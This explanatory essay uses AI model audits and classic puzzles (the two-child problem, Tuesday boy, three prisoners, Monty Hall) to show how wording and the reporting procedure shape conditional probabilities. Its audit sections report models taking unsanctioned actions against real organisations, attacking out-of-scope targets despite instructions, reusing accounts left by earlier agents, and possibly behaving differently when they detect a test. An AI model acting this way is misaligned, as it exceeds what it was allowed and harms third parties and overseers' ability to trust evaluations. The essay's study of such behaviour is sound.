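# How the wording of evidence changes probabilities in audits of AI models

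## What can an audit sentence say about a model?

In an audit of an AI model, an organisation tests the model systematically and reports the results to people who did not see the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word only for work by outside parties with deep access to non-public information, who check a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against standards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, for any formalised evaluation of a model by an organisation, including a developer's tests of its own product. It splits the process into designing the test, running it and publishing the results. At the publishing stage, the auditor chooses among several true sentences that the same results support, and a reader can come away with quite different probabilities depending on that choice.

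A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can go differently. Auditors therefore repeat the task. A run is one execution of a model on one task with stated settings; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A property is a yes-or-no feature that the auditor looks for, such as whether the model took an action its instructions forbade.

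A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether a run has the property. Two graders can disagree about the same run although both work as designed. Anthropic describes a booking agent that ends its transcript (the complete record of the run) by announcing that it has booked a flight. If the database holds no reservation, a grader that reads only the transcript would pass the run, and one that checks the database would fail it. Graders also miss things. Anthropic had an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts for rogue behaviour during tests and disclosed three incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company later had to add a fourth incident.

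### One log, several true sentences

Take an auditor who makes 100 runs of a model on one task, with a grader that never errs. In run 17 the model takes the forbidden action. In the other 99 it does not. The auditor can now truthfully write any of the following:

- "At least one of the 100 runs had the property." This is an existence claim.
- "Run 17 had the property." This is a named-run claim, because it identifies the run.
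- "One run in 100 had the property." This is a rate claim, which gives how many runs out of how many.

"No run after run 17 had the property" would also be true. A statement that no run in a stated set had the property is a zero result.

The named-run claim and the rate claim each entail the existence claim, and there are no other entailments among the three. "Run 17 had it" is compatible with any total from 1 to 100, and "one run in 100" doesn't identify the run. We can measure how much each claim rules out by counting possible logs. With a yes or a no for each of 100 runs, there are 2^100 possible logs. The existence claim excludes only the log with no positive runs, while the named-run claim excludes half of all possible logs. The rate claim leaves 100 logs, one for each run that could be the single positive. The rate claim and the named-run claim together leave only the auditor's actual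 log.

Real logs allow more sentences still. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set seven models a hacking challenge in July 2026, with the internet open and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, 10 of them with unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and 19 such actions in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and 2 actions, both in a single run. From this an honest writer could report that:

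- at least one run went wrong;
- 10 runs in 122 did (8.2%);
- 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs did (20.9%, since only one of the ten belonged to Sol);
- 1 of the 35 Sol runs did (2.9%);
- none of the 44 runs of the other five models did.

"Nineteen unsanctioned actions" is also true and sounds worse than "ten runs", but its unit of count (the thing being counted) is actions instead of runs.

### What belongs to the run and what belongs to the model

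"Took a forbidden action" is a property of run 17, and the transcript shows whether it is true. A reader usually cares more about a property of the model, which is a disposition. Here that means the probability that a run will have the property. This probability, the per-try rate, belongs to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) together with the settings under which someone runs them. Anthropic makes the point about agents, where an evaluation always covers both the model and the software that feeds it instructions and carries out its actions.

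AISI's later work shows how much the settings matter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These runs took place in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only the local, listed systems were in scope, Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. AISI also warned that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. The 29.2% figure therefore has no definite meaning unless the settings are given with it.

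The point where a run starts is also a setting. Anthropic took a transcript from the July incident and let models continue from a particular moment in it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack on the code-sharing site GitHub in 83% of these replays, against 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in about 21% of AISI's full runs. The two figures are compatible because the full runs began at the start of a task, while the replays began well along a path that had already led to an attack once.

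Conclusions about a model are most likely to be wrong when they rest on a single run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studied how models answer harmful requests, found that a prompt judged "safe" in one evaluation may draw a harmful answer under other sampling conditions. It estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and at least ten for deployment decisions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues that three runs or fewer cannot establish reliability, because its estimates of the failure rate were near zero at first and stabilized only after a moderate number of repetitions. But the two papers have different aims. A few runs may be enough to classify a prompt as "safe" or "harmful" fairly dependably, but far too few to estimate how often the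 model fails on it.

The step from what happened in the observed runs to what the model does in general is harder to notice in rate claims than in the others, because "one run in 100" can be a count of the first or an estimate of the second. Accuracy scores have the same ambiguity. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A single percentage may refer to either, and the accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it.

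### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

To work out what a sentence is worth, a reader needs conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose an auditor has made 1,000 runs, some with internet access and some without:

| | Forbidden action | No forbidden action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| No internet access | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

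Of the 200 runs with internet access, 10 contained a forbidden action, so the probability of a forbidden action given internet access is 10/200, or 5%. A total of 18 runs contained a forbidden action, including the same 10, so the probability of internet access given a forbidden action is 10/18, or about 56%. Confusing these two probabilities is a very common mistake.

Now someone draws one of the 1,000 runs at random. Before looking at it, a reader gives a probability of 200/1,000, or 20%, to the hypothesis that it had internet access. This is the prior. Then the reader learns that the run contains a forbidden action. The likelihood is how probable that evidence is under each hypothesis: 5% with access and 8/800, or 1%, without. The probability after the evidence, 56%, is the posterior. Bayes' rule gets from the first to the last without the table. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

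P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E),

where P(E) adds up the ways in which the evidence can arise, with H true and with H false. Here that is 0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.010/0.018, which is 56% again.

The probability moved far from the prior of 20% because the evidence was five times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A true sentence that was about equally probable under both would have been poor evidence, because it would have left the probability close to 20%.

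### "At least one" and run 17

Someone who reads about the 100 runs may want to know whether run 17 had the property, whether other runs had it, and how often the model will show it in future. Assume for now that the rate is known to be 1% per run and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for another. Before reading anything, the reader gives run 17 a probability of 1%. The existence claim, that at least one of the 100 runs had the property, raises this probability only to about 1.6%.

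It hardly does. If run 17 had the property, the existence claim is certain to be true. But if run 17 did not have it, the claim is still true whenever any of the other 99 did, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99^99, or 63.0%. The evidence is only about 1.6 times as probable with run 17 positive as without. For a per-try rate p and n runs, Bayes' rule reduces to

P(a given run has it, given that at least one has) = p / (1 − (1 − p)^n).

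The numerator is p because the claim is true whenever run 17 is positive. The denominator is one minus the probability that all n runs are negative. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the posterior is 0.01/(1 − 0.366) = 0.01/0.634, or about 1.6%, up from 1%.

The same result may be easier to believe in whole numbers. In 10,000 audits of 100 runs each, about 3,660 would have no run with the property, and the existence claim would be true in the other 6,340. Run 17 would have the property in 100 audits, all of them among the 6,340, so its probability given the existence claim is 100/6,340, or 1.58%.

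The more runs a log contains, the less "at least one" raises the probability that any particular run was positive. With 10 runs instead of 100, it would raise that probability from 1% to 10.5%. With 1,000 runs, the probability would stay barely above 1%, because a log that long almost certainly contains a positive run anyway. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment on this scale, with 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, 74% of the queries drew at least one harmful answer, compared with 1.6% when the model gave a single answer built from its most probable words. If a query's rate is one harmful answer in 10,000, learning that it belongs to the 74% would raise the probability that any particular answer is harmful from 0.01% to about 0.016%.

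The other sentences about the 100-run log distribute their information differently. With the rate still fixed at 1%, the probabilities come out as follows, where run 101 stands for any future run under the same settings:

| What the reader learns | Run 17 has it | Run 18 has it | Run 101 will have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of the 100 runs had it | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1% |
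| Run 17 had it | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Exactly one of the 100 runs had it | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Run 17 had it and no other run did | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The named-run claim settles whether run 17 is positive and does not change the probability for run 18. The rate claim is logically stronger than the existence claim, yet it gives run 17 a lower probability, 1% instead of 1.6%, because it rules out every log with two or more positive runs. Run 17 then has a one in 100 chance of being the only positive run.

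The last column stays the same only because the example fixes the rate in advance. A real auditor seldom knows the rate, so a positive run is also evidence about it. Even so, showing that a model can do something falls far short of showing how often it will. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) separates capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. It quotes a study of model deception whose researchers had a single example, called it an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about likelihood. AISI similarly said that its July incident showed the behaviour was possible, but that it could not yet estimate how likely the behaviour was in other contexts.

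Independence is also an assumption, and it didn't hold in AISI's runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. After that, a positive run did change the probabilities for later runs.

The 1.6% also depends on the selection rule, the procedure that decides which runs the auditor makes, which one the report mentions, and in what words. Staufer and colleagues warn that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading. The calculation assumes the auditor checks all 100 runs and writes "at least one" whenever that is true, whichever run makes it true. If the auditor had looked only at run 17 and written the same words because of what happened there, a reader who knew this would give run 17 a probability of 100%. With two runs and a rate of one half, the same formula covers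 the two-child puzzle, a well-known dispute over what follows from "at least one".

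## Why do "at least one is a boy" and "the older child is a boy" give different answers?

Martin Gardner published the two-child puzzle in 1959 in his *Scientific American* column on mathematical games. Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? Mr. Jones has two children, and the older one is a girl. What is the probability that both are girls? *Math Puzzle*, a later version of the column in *Scientific American*, gives 1/3 for Smith and 1/2 for Jones. Jones's answer would also be 1/2 if his question were about boys instead of girls. "At least one is a boy" corresponds to an existence claim, and "the older child is a boy" corresponds to a named-run claim.

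### Counting the families

Suppose that every child is as likely to be a boy as a girl, and that the sex of one child has no bearing on the sex of the other. Two-child families then come in four equally likely kinds. Suppose also that someone draws the family at random from all the families of which the sentence is true. (Gardner's wording left this open, as he later admitted and as Khovanova recounts in *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (2011).)

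| Family, older child first | "The older child is a boy" | "At least one is a boy" |
|---|---|---|
| Boy, boy | true | true |
| Boy, girl | true | true |
| Girl, boy | false | true |
| Girl, girl | false | false |

"The older child is a boy" is true of two kinds of family, one of which has two boys, so the probability of two boys is 1/2. "At least one is a boy" is true of three kinds, only one of which has two boys, so the probability is 1/3.

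Both sentences are true of every two-boy family and false of every two-girl family, so they differ only for families with one boy and one girl. "At least one is a boy" is true of all these mixed families, while "the older child is a boy" is true of only half of them and therefore rules out more of the alternatives to two boys. The prior probability of two boys is 1/4, and both sentences are certain to be true if there are two boys. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is therefore 1/4 divided by the overall probability that the sentence is true. That probability is 3/4 for "at least one is a boy", which gives a posterior of 1/3, and 1/2 for "the older child is a boy", which gives a posterior of 1/2.

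For Jones, the probability of two boys is 1/2 because the other child is the younger one, whose sex is still a fresh coin toss. Many people also answer 1/2 for Smith because they think of "the other child", but that phrase has no definite reference if both children are boys. We can still ask about a particular child, such as the younger. Two of the three remaining kinds of family have a boy in that position, so the probability that the younger child is a boy is 2/3. The formula for runs gives the same result, 0.5/(1 − 0.5^2) = 2/3. The same is true of the older child. If the two children's sexes were still independent, the probability of two boys would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. It is only 1/3 because the evidence that at least one child is a boy makes the sexes dependent, since the younger child must be a boy if the older is a girl.

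Scientific American has a good argument against giving 1/3 in both cases. Someone flips a coin and covers it, then you flip your own coin and get heads. Your coin can't affect the covered one, so the covered coin is still tails with probability 1/2. It would be a mistake to reason only that at least one of the two coins is heads and conclude that the covered one is tails with probability 2/3. You know which coin is heads, and this excludes the case in which yours is tails and the covered coin is heads.

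Real births fit the assumptions only roughly. *The Most Widely Publicized Gender Problem in Human Genetics* (Stansfield and Carlton, 2009) gives the answer 1/3 on the condition that the sexes are equally common and families are distributed as if births were independent. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) puts the probability of a girl at about 0.485, which makes the probability of a boy about 0.515. The probability of two boys is then 51.5% given the named claim and 0.515^2/(1 − 0.485^2), or 34.7%, given the existence claim. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant surveyed readers who had exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, 35.9% of the 17,946 replies reported two boys. Readers who choose to reply are not a random sample, but the result is much closer to 1/3 than to 1/2.

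Researchers still dispute whether the sexes of siblings are independent. Carlton and Stansfield rejected independence in an earlier analysis. *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss* (2025) defends the coin-toss model against a more recent study, and points out that parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, which distorts counts restricted to larger families. Neither the dispute nor this distortion affects the contrast between the two sentences.

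### The same count with coins

Two-child families with one boy and one girl are twice as common as those with two boys, so the two kinds can't be counted as equally likely. A comment under *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with "Two Boys" Probability Puzzles* proposes counting only three kinds of family: two boys, one of each, and two girls. "At least one is a boy" would then leave two kinds and an answer of 1/2. But treating the three kinds as equally likely would also imply that a third of all two-child families have two boys, when the correct figure is a quarter.

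In Joseph Bertrand's box problem, from 1889, one box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each. Someone picks a box at random, takes out a coin at random and sees that it is gold. The coin is equally likely to be any of the three gold coins, and two of those are in the all-gold box, so the other coin in the chosen box is gold with probability 2/3. If the person had learned only that the box held at least one gold coin, the all-gold box and the mixed box would be equally likely, and the probability would be 1/2.

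Pointing to a particular coin raises the probability here for the same reason as with the children. A draw from the mixed box is silver half the time, so seeing gold rules out half the draws from that box. The probabilities are higher than for the children because there is only one mixed box for each all-gold box. Paterson and Stinson (2024), in *Daniel Litt's Probability Puzzle*, explain that Bertrand's puzzle starts with equally likely unordered pairs of coins, while Gardner's starts with equally likely ordered pairs of children. If we add a second mixed box, the two puzzles agree. Two of the four gold coins are then in the all-gold box, so the probability for the drawn coin is 1/2. "At least one gold coin" leaves three equally likely boxes, only one of which is all gold, so the probability is 1/3.

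Unlike the sexes of the two children, the colors of the two coins in Bertrand's boxes are not independent. Drawing a gold coin is evidence about which box it came from, and so about the other coin in that box, much as a positive run is evidence about a model's unknown rate.

### A boy born on a Tuesday

Some sentences describe the boy in more detail than "at least one is a boy" without quite identifying him, as "the older child is a boy" does. Gary Foshee presented the best-known example at the Ninth Gathering 4 Gardner, a conference in March 2010, as Lynch reports in *The Two-Child Paradox* (2011). Foshee said he had two children, one of them a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that both were boys.

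If all weekdays are equally likely, each child is one of 14 equally likely types (two sexes times seven days), and a family is one of 14 × 14 = 196 equally likely combinations. We then count the combinations that contain a Tuesday boy:

- An older Tuesday boy with a younger girl: 7, one for each day on which the girl may have been born.
- An older girl with a younger Tuesday boy: 7.
- Two boys, at least one of them a Tuesday boy: 13. There are 7 with an older Tuesday boy and 7 with a younger one, but the family in which both are Tuesday boys appears in both groups.

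That makes 27 combinations, 13 of them with two boys, so the probability of two boys is 13/27, or 48.1%. The answer is not exactly 1/2 because of the overlap. Without it, there would be 14 two-boy combinations and 14 mixed ones.

Khovanova gives the general formula (2d − 1)/(4d − 1) for a week of d days. When d = 1, every boy fits the description, and the probability is 1/3. When d = 365, which corresponds to a boy with a particular birthday, the probability is 729/1,459, or 49.97%.

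The probability of two boys is 13/27 given a boy born on a Tuesday, and the same is true for any other day of the week. It doesn't follow that the probability is 13/27 given at least one boy, even though every boy was born on some day. Reasoning by cases here requires cases that exclude one another, and a family can have both a Tuesday boy and a Wednesday boy. *Variations on the two-child problem* (Börgers and Nour Eddine, 2023) identifies this error in a parallel argument about boys' names.

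The seven groups of 27 combinations have 189 entries in total, but only 147 of the 196 possible combinations contain a boy. The 42 extra entries arise because each two-boy combination with sons born on different days appears in two groups. Of the 189 entries, 91 have two boys, which is 13/27. If each combination is counted only once, 49 of the 147 have two boys, which is 1/3.

### Why a rare description works like a name

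In a variant about names, the known child is a girl called Florida, and the question is whether the other child is a boy. Let r be the fraction of girls with that name, and suppose for now that parents name each girl independently, so that two sisters could both be Florida. A mixed family has one girl and therefore contains a Florida with probability r. A two-girl family contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^2, or 2r − r^2. Mixed families are twice as common as two-girl families, so

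P(the other child is a boy) = 2r / (2r + 2r − r^2) = 2/(4 − r).

Suppose one girl in 50 is named Florida. Among 10,000 two-child families, 5,000 have a boy and a girl, and 100 of those have a girl named Florida. Another 2,500 have two girls, and 99 of those have at least one named Florida. The other child is therefore a boy in 100 of the 199 families with a Florida, or 50.3%.

| Share of girls who fit the description | The other child is a boy | Both are girls |
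|---|---|---|
| All | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| 1 in 7 | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.01% | 49.99% |

The row for 1 in 7 is the Tuesday puzzle with girls in place of boys. Börgers and Nour Eddine compare the family with two boys, or here two girls, to someone with two raffle tickets. The second ticket helps more when winning is harder. If every ticket wins, the second adds nothing. In the same way, a two-girl family is no more likely than a mixed one to contain "a girl", and there are twice as many mixed families. If winning tickets are very rare, the second almost doubles the chance of winning, because the two tickets hardly ever both win. Two-girl families are then almost twice as likely as mixed families to fit the description, which nearly cancels the mixed families' advantage in numbers.

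"The older child is a girl" has the same effect for the same reason. It is true of all two-girl families and half of the mixed ones, so it is exactly twice as likely to be true of a two-girl family as of a mixed one. There is no overlap to subtract because a family has only one older child. Neufeld and Finnestad's *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (2021) quotes the psychologist Ruma Falk, who described individuality as "an extremely narrow specification whose probability is infinitesimal".

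A detail has this effect only if it can distinguish one child from the other. Suppose siblings always have the same hair colour. "At least one is a boy with black hair" then still gives 1/3 for two boys, because every black-haired family with at least one boy fits the description, whether it has one boy or two.

Details in an audit report work in the same way. Suppose an auditor makes two independent runs of a model that is known to show a certain property in 20% of runs. In 10,000 such pairs, both runs have the property in 400 and exactly one has it in 3,200. If the auditor reports that at least one run had the property, the probability that both did is 400/3,600, or 11.1%. If the auditor reports that the first run had it, the probability is 400/2,000, or 20%. Now suppose the model also deletes a file in one out of ten runs with the property, and the auditor reports that at least one run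 had both the property and a deletion. This is true of 76 (19%) of the 400 pairs in which both runs had the property, and 320 of the 3,200 pairs in which only one did. The probability that both runs had the property is now 76/396, or 19.2%, almost as high as if the auditor had identified the run. Adding the model's name to the report would not change the probability, because both runs used the same model.

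### Does the rarity of a name matter?

In practice parents don't give two daughters the same first name. D'Agostini (2010), in *On the so called Boy or Girl Paradox*, argues that if we take this into account, the rarity of the name has no effect. Suppose that the older child is a girl called Florida with probability r/2, and that the same is true of the younger child. In either case, her sibling is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. Florida can therefore be the older or the younger child, with a brother or a sister, which gives four kinds of family, each with probability r/4. These don't overlap, because no family has two Floridas. Two of the four include a brother, so the probability that Florida's sibling is a boy is exactly 1/2 for any r that the model allows.

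D'Agostini concludes that we only need to be able to point to a child as "that one", even without the name, whether as the older child, the actress in a film or the secretary of a certain hospital department. For descriptions that could fit both sisters, such as playing tennis, he accepts the formula with r.

An identifying description need not be rare. Neufeld and Finnestad describe a pack of four cards, the aces and twos of hearts and spades, from which a player receives two. Of the six possible hands, five contain an ace and one contains both, so the probability of two aces given "at least one ace" is 1/5. Three hands contain the ace of hearts, so the probability given "the ace of hearts" is 1/3. Half of the aces in the pack are hearts, but no hand can contain two aces of hearts.

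The answer to the Tuesday puzzle is also exactly 1/2 if siblings never share a weekday of birth. Of the 24 possible combinations that include a Tuesday boy, 12 have two boys (6 with him as the older child and 6 as the younger) and 12 have a boy and a girl. The comment on *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology* that supplied the hair-colour example gives 6/13 for this case, but it wrongly counts two combinations in which a boy and a girl were both born on a Tuesday.

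Börgers and Nour Eddine show, however, that a ban on duplicate names doesn't by itself make rarity irrelevant. They assume that parents call any newborn boy Adam with probability p unless he already has an older brother called Adam. The probability that a two-boy family has an Adam is then p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p^2, the same as if duplicates were allowed. This is because if parents named their sons freely and every family with two Adams then renamed one of them, the same families would still have an Adam. The probability that the other child is a girl is still 2/(4 − p), where p is now the frequency of the name. In their simulation of a billion families with p = 1/50, 49.747% of the families with an Adam had two boys, compared with 49.75% from the formula.

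D'Agostini had already come across this result and called it a "pitfall". He thinks anyone who reaches it has either allowed duplicate names or made a mistake in reasoning. Börgers and Nour Eddine reach it without doing either, because they make a different assumption about how often parents give the name to a younger child. When p is 2%, a younger boy with an older brother is called Adam 1.96% of the time, because some of the older brothers already have the name. D'Agostini requires the name to be equally common among older and younger girls. To make up for families in which the older sister is already called Florida, a younger girl whose older sister has another name must be called Florida with a slightly higher probability, r/(1 − r), which is 2.04% when r is 2%.

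Paindaveine and Spindel (2023), in *Revisiting the name variant of the two-children problem*, identify this equality as the often unstated assumption behind the answer of 1/2. They compare it with a model in which parents draw the first daughter's name with probability proportional to its popularity, then draw the second daughter's the same way from the remaining names. Under this model, the probability that the other child is a boy can take any value between 0 and 2/3, and it is exactly 1/2 if all names are equally popular.

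The probability that the other child is a boy can also fall below 1/2, although the formula 2/(4 − r) never gives a value that low. Suppose that half of all first daughters are called Mary, 1% are called Florida, and the rest have many different, very rare names. When the older sister is called Mary, her parents don't reuse the name, so the chance that the younger is called Florida doubles to 2%. A two-girl family then has a Florida with a probability of about 2.49%: 1% from the older girl, 1% from younger sisters of a Mary and 0.49% from other younger sisters. A mixed family has one with a probability of 1%, and mixed families are twice as common, so the other child is a boy with probability 2/(2 + 2.49), or 44.5%.

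D'Agostini defends his assumption by arguing that "eldest" and "youngest" are mere labels to someone who knows nothing about the family. This argument is weak here because parents name their children in order of birth, and a popular name may well go to the first daughter. How often younger girls receive a name depends on parents' choices, and Paindaveine and Spindel suggest comparing the name's frequency among older and younger girls. D'Agostini is right that we don't need a rare name if we can point to a child in some other way, but he is wrong to claim that everyone who finds an effect of rarity has allowed duplicate names or reasoned badly.

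A description that fits only one child doesn't always make the probability of two boys 1/2. Börgers and Nour Eddine consider a Mr. Smith whose first-born boy is called Adam, where "first-born boy" means the older of two sons or an only son. The probability that he has two boys is 1/3, because every family with a son has exactly one first-born boy, so two-boy families have no extra chance of having one called Adam. "The older child" picks out a child whatever its sex, whereas "the first-born boy" picks one out only after we have looked for a boy. "Run 17" and "the first run that had the property" differ in the same way. Run 17 exists whatever the model did in it, whereas a first run with the property exists in every log that has at least one such run.

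## Does the probability depend on the sentence or on how it came to be said?

The answer of 1/3 for Mr. Smith assumes that someone drew his family at random from all two-child families with at least one boy. Gardner (1959), in *Probability and Ambiguity*, a second column from the same year, conceded that without such an assumption the question has no single answer, because the answer depends on the procedure that produced the information "at least one is a boy". As Khovanova recounts, he described two procedures with different answers:

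- Someone lists all two-child families with at least one boy and picks Smith's family from the list at random.
- Someone picks Smith's family at random from all two-child families, and Smith then makes a statement. A father of two boys reports at least one boy, and a father of two girls reports at least one girl. A father with one of each flips a coin to choose between the two statements.

The first procedure gives 1/3, as before. Among 400 two-child families, about 100 have two boys, 200 have one of each and 100 have two girls. Under the second procedure, the coin flip, all 100 fathers of two boys say "at least one is a boy", and so do about 100 of the 200 fathers with one of each, so the probability of two boys is 100/200, or 1/2. The sentence is true of the same 300 families under both procedures, but under the coin-flip procedure about 100 of those fathers say something else.

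Khovanova adds two procedures that move the probability of two boys to 0 and to 1. A father who likes to brag about his sons says "I have two boys" whenever he can, so he says "at least one is a boy" only when he has one of each, and the probability is 0. A father who prefers to talk about girls mentions a daughter whenever he has one, so when he says "at least one is a boy", both are boys, and the probability is 1. Khovanova also reports that many men who defended 1/3 to her had tacitly assumed that a father with a son and a daughter wouldn't bother to mention the daughter.

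Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, argue that such puzzles are difficult because one must choose what to condition on. They argue that the probability space (the list of possibilities with their probabilities) must represent both the outcome and the experiment that produced it. For Smith, each possibility then combines a family with a statement, such as "one of each, and he mentions the boy", instead of being just one of the four kinds of family.

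In one of their examples, the evidence is a meeting instead of a statement. Smith, a father of two, is out walking with a boy and introduces him as his son. If fathers choose at random which child to take along, a father of two boys is twice as likely to be out with a boy as a father with one of each, so the other child is a boy with probability 1/2. If fathers always take a son when they have one, the probability is 1/3.

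### A formula for the informant's habits

We can express the father's habits as a number. Let q be the probability that he says "at least one is a boy" when he has one of each. Suppose that he always says it when he has two boys. He never says it when he has two girls, because it would be false. By Bayes' rule,

P(two boys, given that he says it) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × q) = 1/(1 + 2q).

The 2 is there because families with one of each are twice as common as families with two boys.

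| q | What a father with one of each does | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always mentions the boy | 33.3% |
| 3/4 | Mentions the boy three times out of four | 40% |
| 1/2 | Flips a coin | 50% |
| 1/4 | Mentions the boy one time in four | 66.7% |
| 0 | Always mentions the girl | 100% |

The bragging father doesn't fit this formula, because he never says "at least one" when he has two boys. If r is the probability that a father of two boys says it, the formula becomes r/(r + 2q), and for the bragging father r is 0. Only the ratio of r to q matters, so the probability of two boys is 1/3 for any father who is equally likely to say "at least one is a boy" whether he has one boy or two, even if he says it only one time in ten.

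A listener who doesn't know q can average it over the values that seem possible. If q is equally likely to be 1 or 1/2, the average is 3/4 and the probability of two boys is 40%. This is slightly below 41.7%, the midpoint between the two separate answers, because a father who always mentions a boy is more likely to have said the sentence, so hearing it makes q = 1 more likely. If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/2 and the probability of two boys is 50%.

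A direct question removes the uncertainty, because the person asking chooses the subject and the father's preferences don't affect the answer. Khovanova suggests picking a father of two at random and asking him, yes or no, whether he has a son born on a Tuesday. If fathers answer truthfully, every father with such a son says yes, so the probability of two boys given a "yes" is 13/27, as in the enumeration of families by weekday. A "yes" to "Do you have at least one boy?" gives a probability of 1/3.

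Gary Foshee, however, volunteered the information about his Tuesday boy. *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the evidence is what Foshee said, and that a solver therefore needs a model of what else he might have said. Khovanova works out four such models, each of which starts with random fathers of two:

| Procedure that led to "I have a son born on a Tuesday" | Probability of two boys |
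|---|---|
| The father picks one of his children by a coin flip and gives its sex and weekday of birth | 1/2 |
| Only fathers with a son take part, and each gives the weekday of a son, chosen at random if he has two | 1/3 |
| Only fathers with a son born on a Tuesday take part, and each says so | 13/27 |
| Only fathers with a child born on a Tuesday take part, and each gives that child's sex, choosing at random if there are two | 1/2 |

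When fathers with a son report a son's weekday, the probability of two boys is 1/3, the same as without the weekday. Fathers of two boys and fathers of one boy each name Tuesday one time in seven, so the weekday doesn't favour either kind of family. The probability rises to 13/27 only if someone decided to look for boys born on Tuesdays before learning about the family. Khovanova calls 13/27 a "wrong solution", which is a little harsh because it is right for one of her own procedures, but it is a mistake to claim that it follows from Foshee's words alone.

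### The three prisoners and Monty Hall

In the three prisoners problem, two of the prisoners a, b and c will die, and each is equally likely to be the survivor. Prisoner a asks the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer never lies and won't tell prisoner a his own fate. He says "b". Prisoner a concludes that the survivor is either himself or c, and that his chance of survival has therefore risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

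Falk (1992) shows that this reasoning leads to an absurdity. If the prisoner's chance rises whichever name he hears, he could raise it just by imagining a conversation with a jailer. The other two prisoners could do the same, and all three would have a survival probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but they must add up to 1 because exactly one prisoner will survive.

A similar argument applies to Smith. Suppose that every father of two says either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", and that a listener always assigns a probability of 1/3 to both children being of the sex mentioned. The listener would then expect a third of these fathers to have two children of the same sex, but half of them do.

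To find the prisoner's actual chance, let q be the probability that the jailer says "b" when both b and c will die. If c is the survivor, the jailer has to say "b". Therefore

P(a survives, given that the jailer says "b") = (1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q/(1 + q).

If the jailer flips a coin when he has a choice, prisoner a's chance of surviving after hearing "b" is still 1/3, so he has learned nothing about his own fate. If the jailer always says "b" when he can, the chance is 1/2. This jailer says "c" only when b is the survivor, so a is certain to die if he hears "c". In 300 cases with this jailer, a hears "b" 200 times and survives in 100 of them, and he hears "c" 100 times and survives in none, so his overall chance is still 1/3.

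Prisoner a could instead have asked, "Will b die?" A "yes" would raise his chance of surviving to 1/2 whatever the jailer's habits, because the jailer would have to say yes both if a survives and if c does. Although a learns that b will die in both conversations, the probabilities can differ because a jailer who picks a name cannot name a, while the answer to the question about b could have been "no".

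The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Many people think the car is now equally likely to be behind either closed door.

In *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, Gill (2010) takes q to be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, the player's choice, and the host could open either of the other doors. If the car is behind door 2, he must open door 3. Once he has opened door 3, the odds in favour of switching are therefore 1 to q, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 1/(1 + q). This is 2/3 if the host flips a coin, 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he can, and 1 if he opens door 3 only when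 he has to.

This differs from the formula for Smith only by the factor of 2. In Smith's case, one boy and one girl, which gives the informant a choice, is twice as common as two boys, which doesn't. On the game show, the car is as likely to be behind door 1, which gives the host a choice, as behind door 2, which doesn't.

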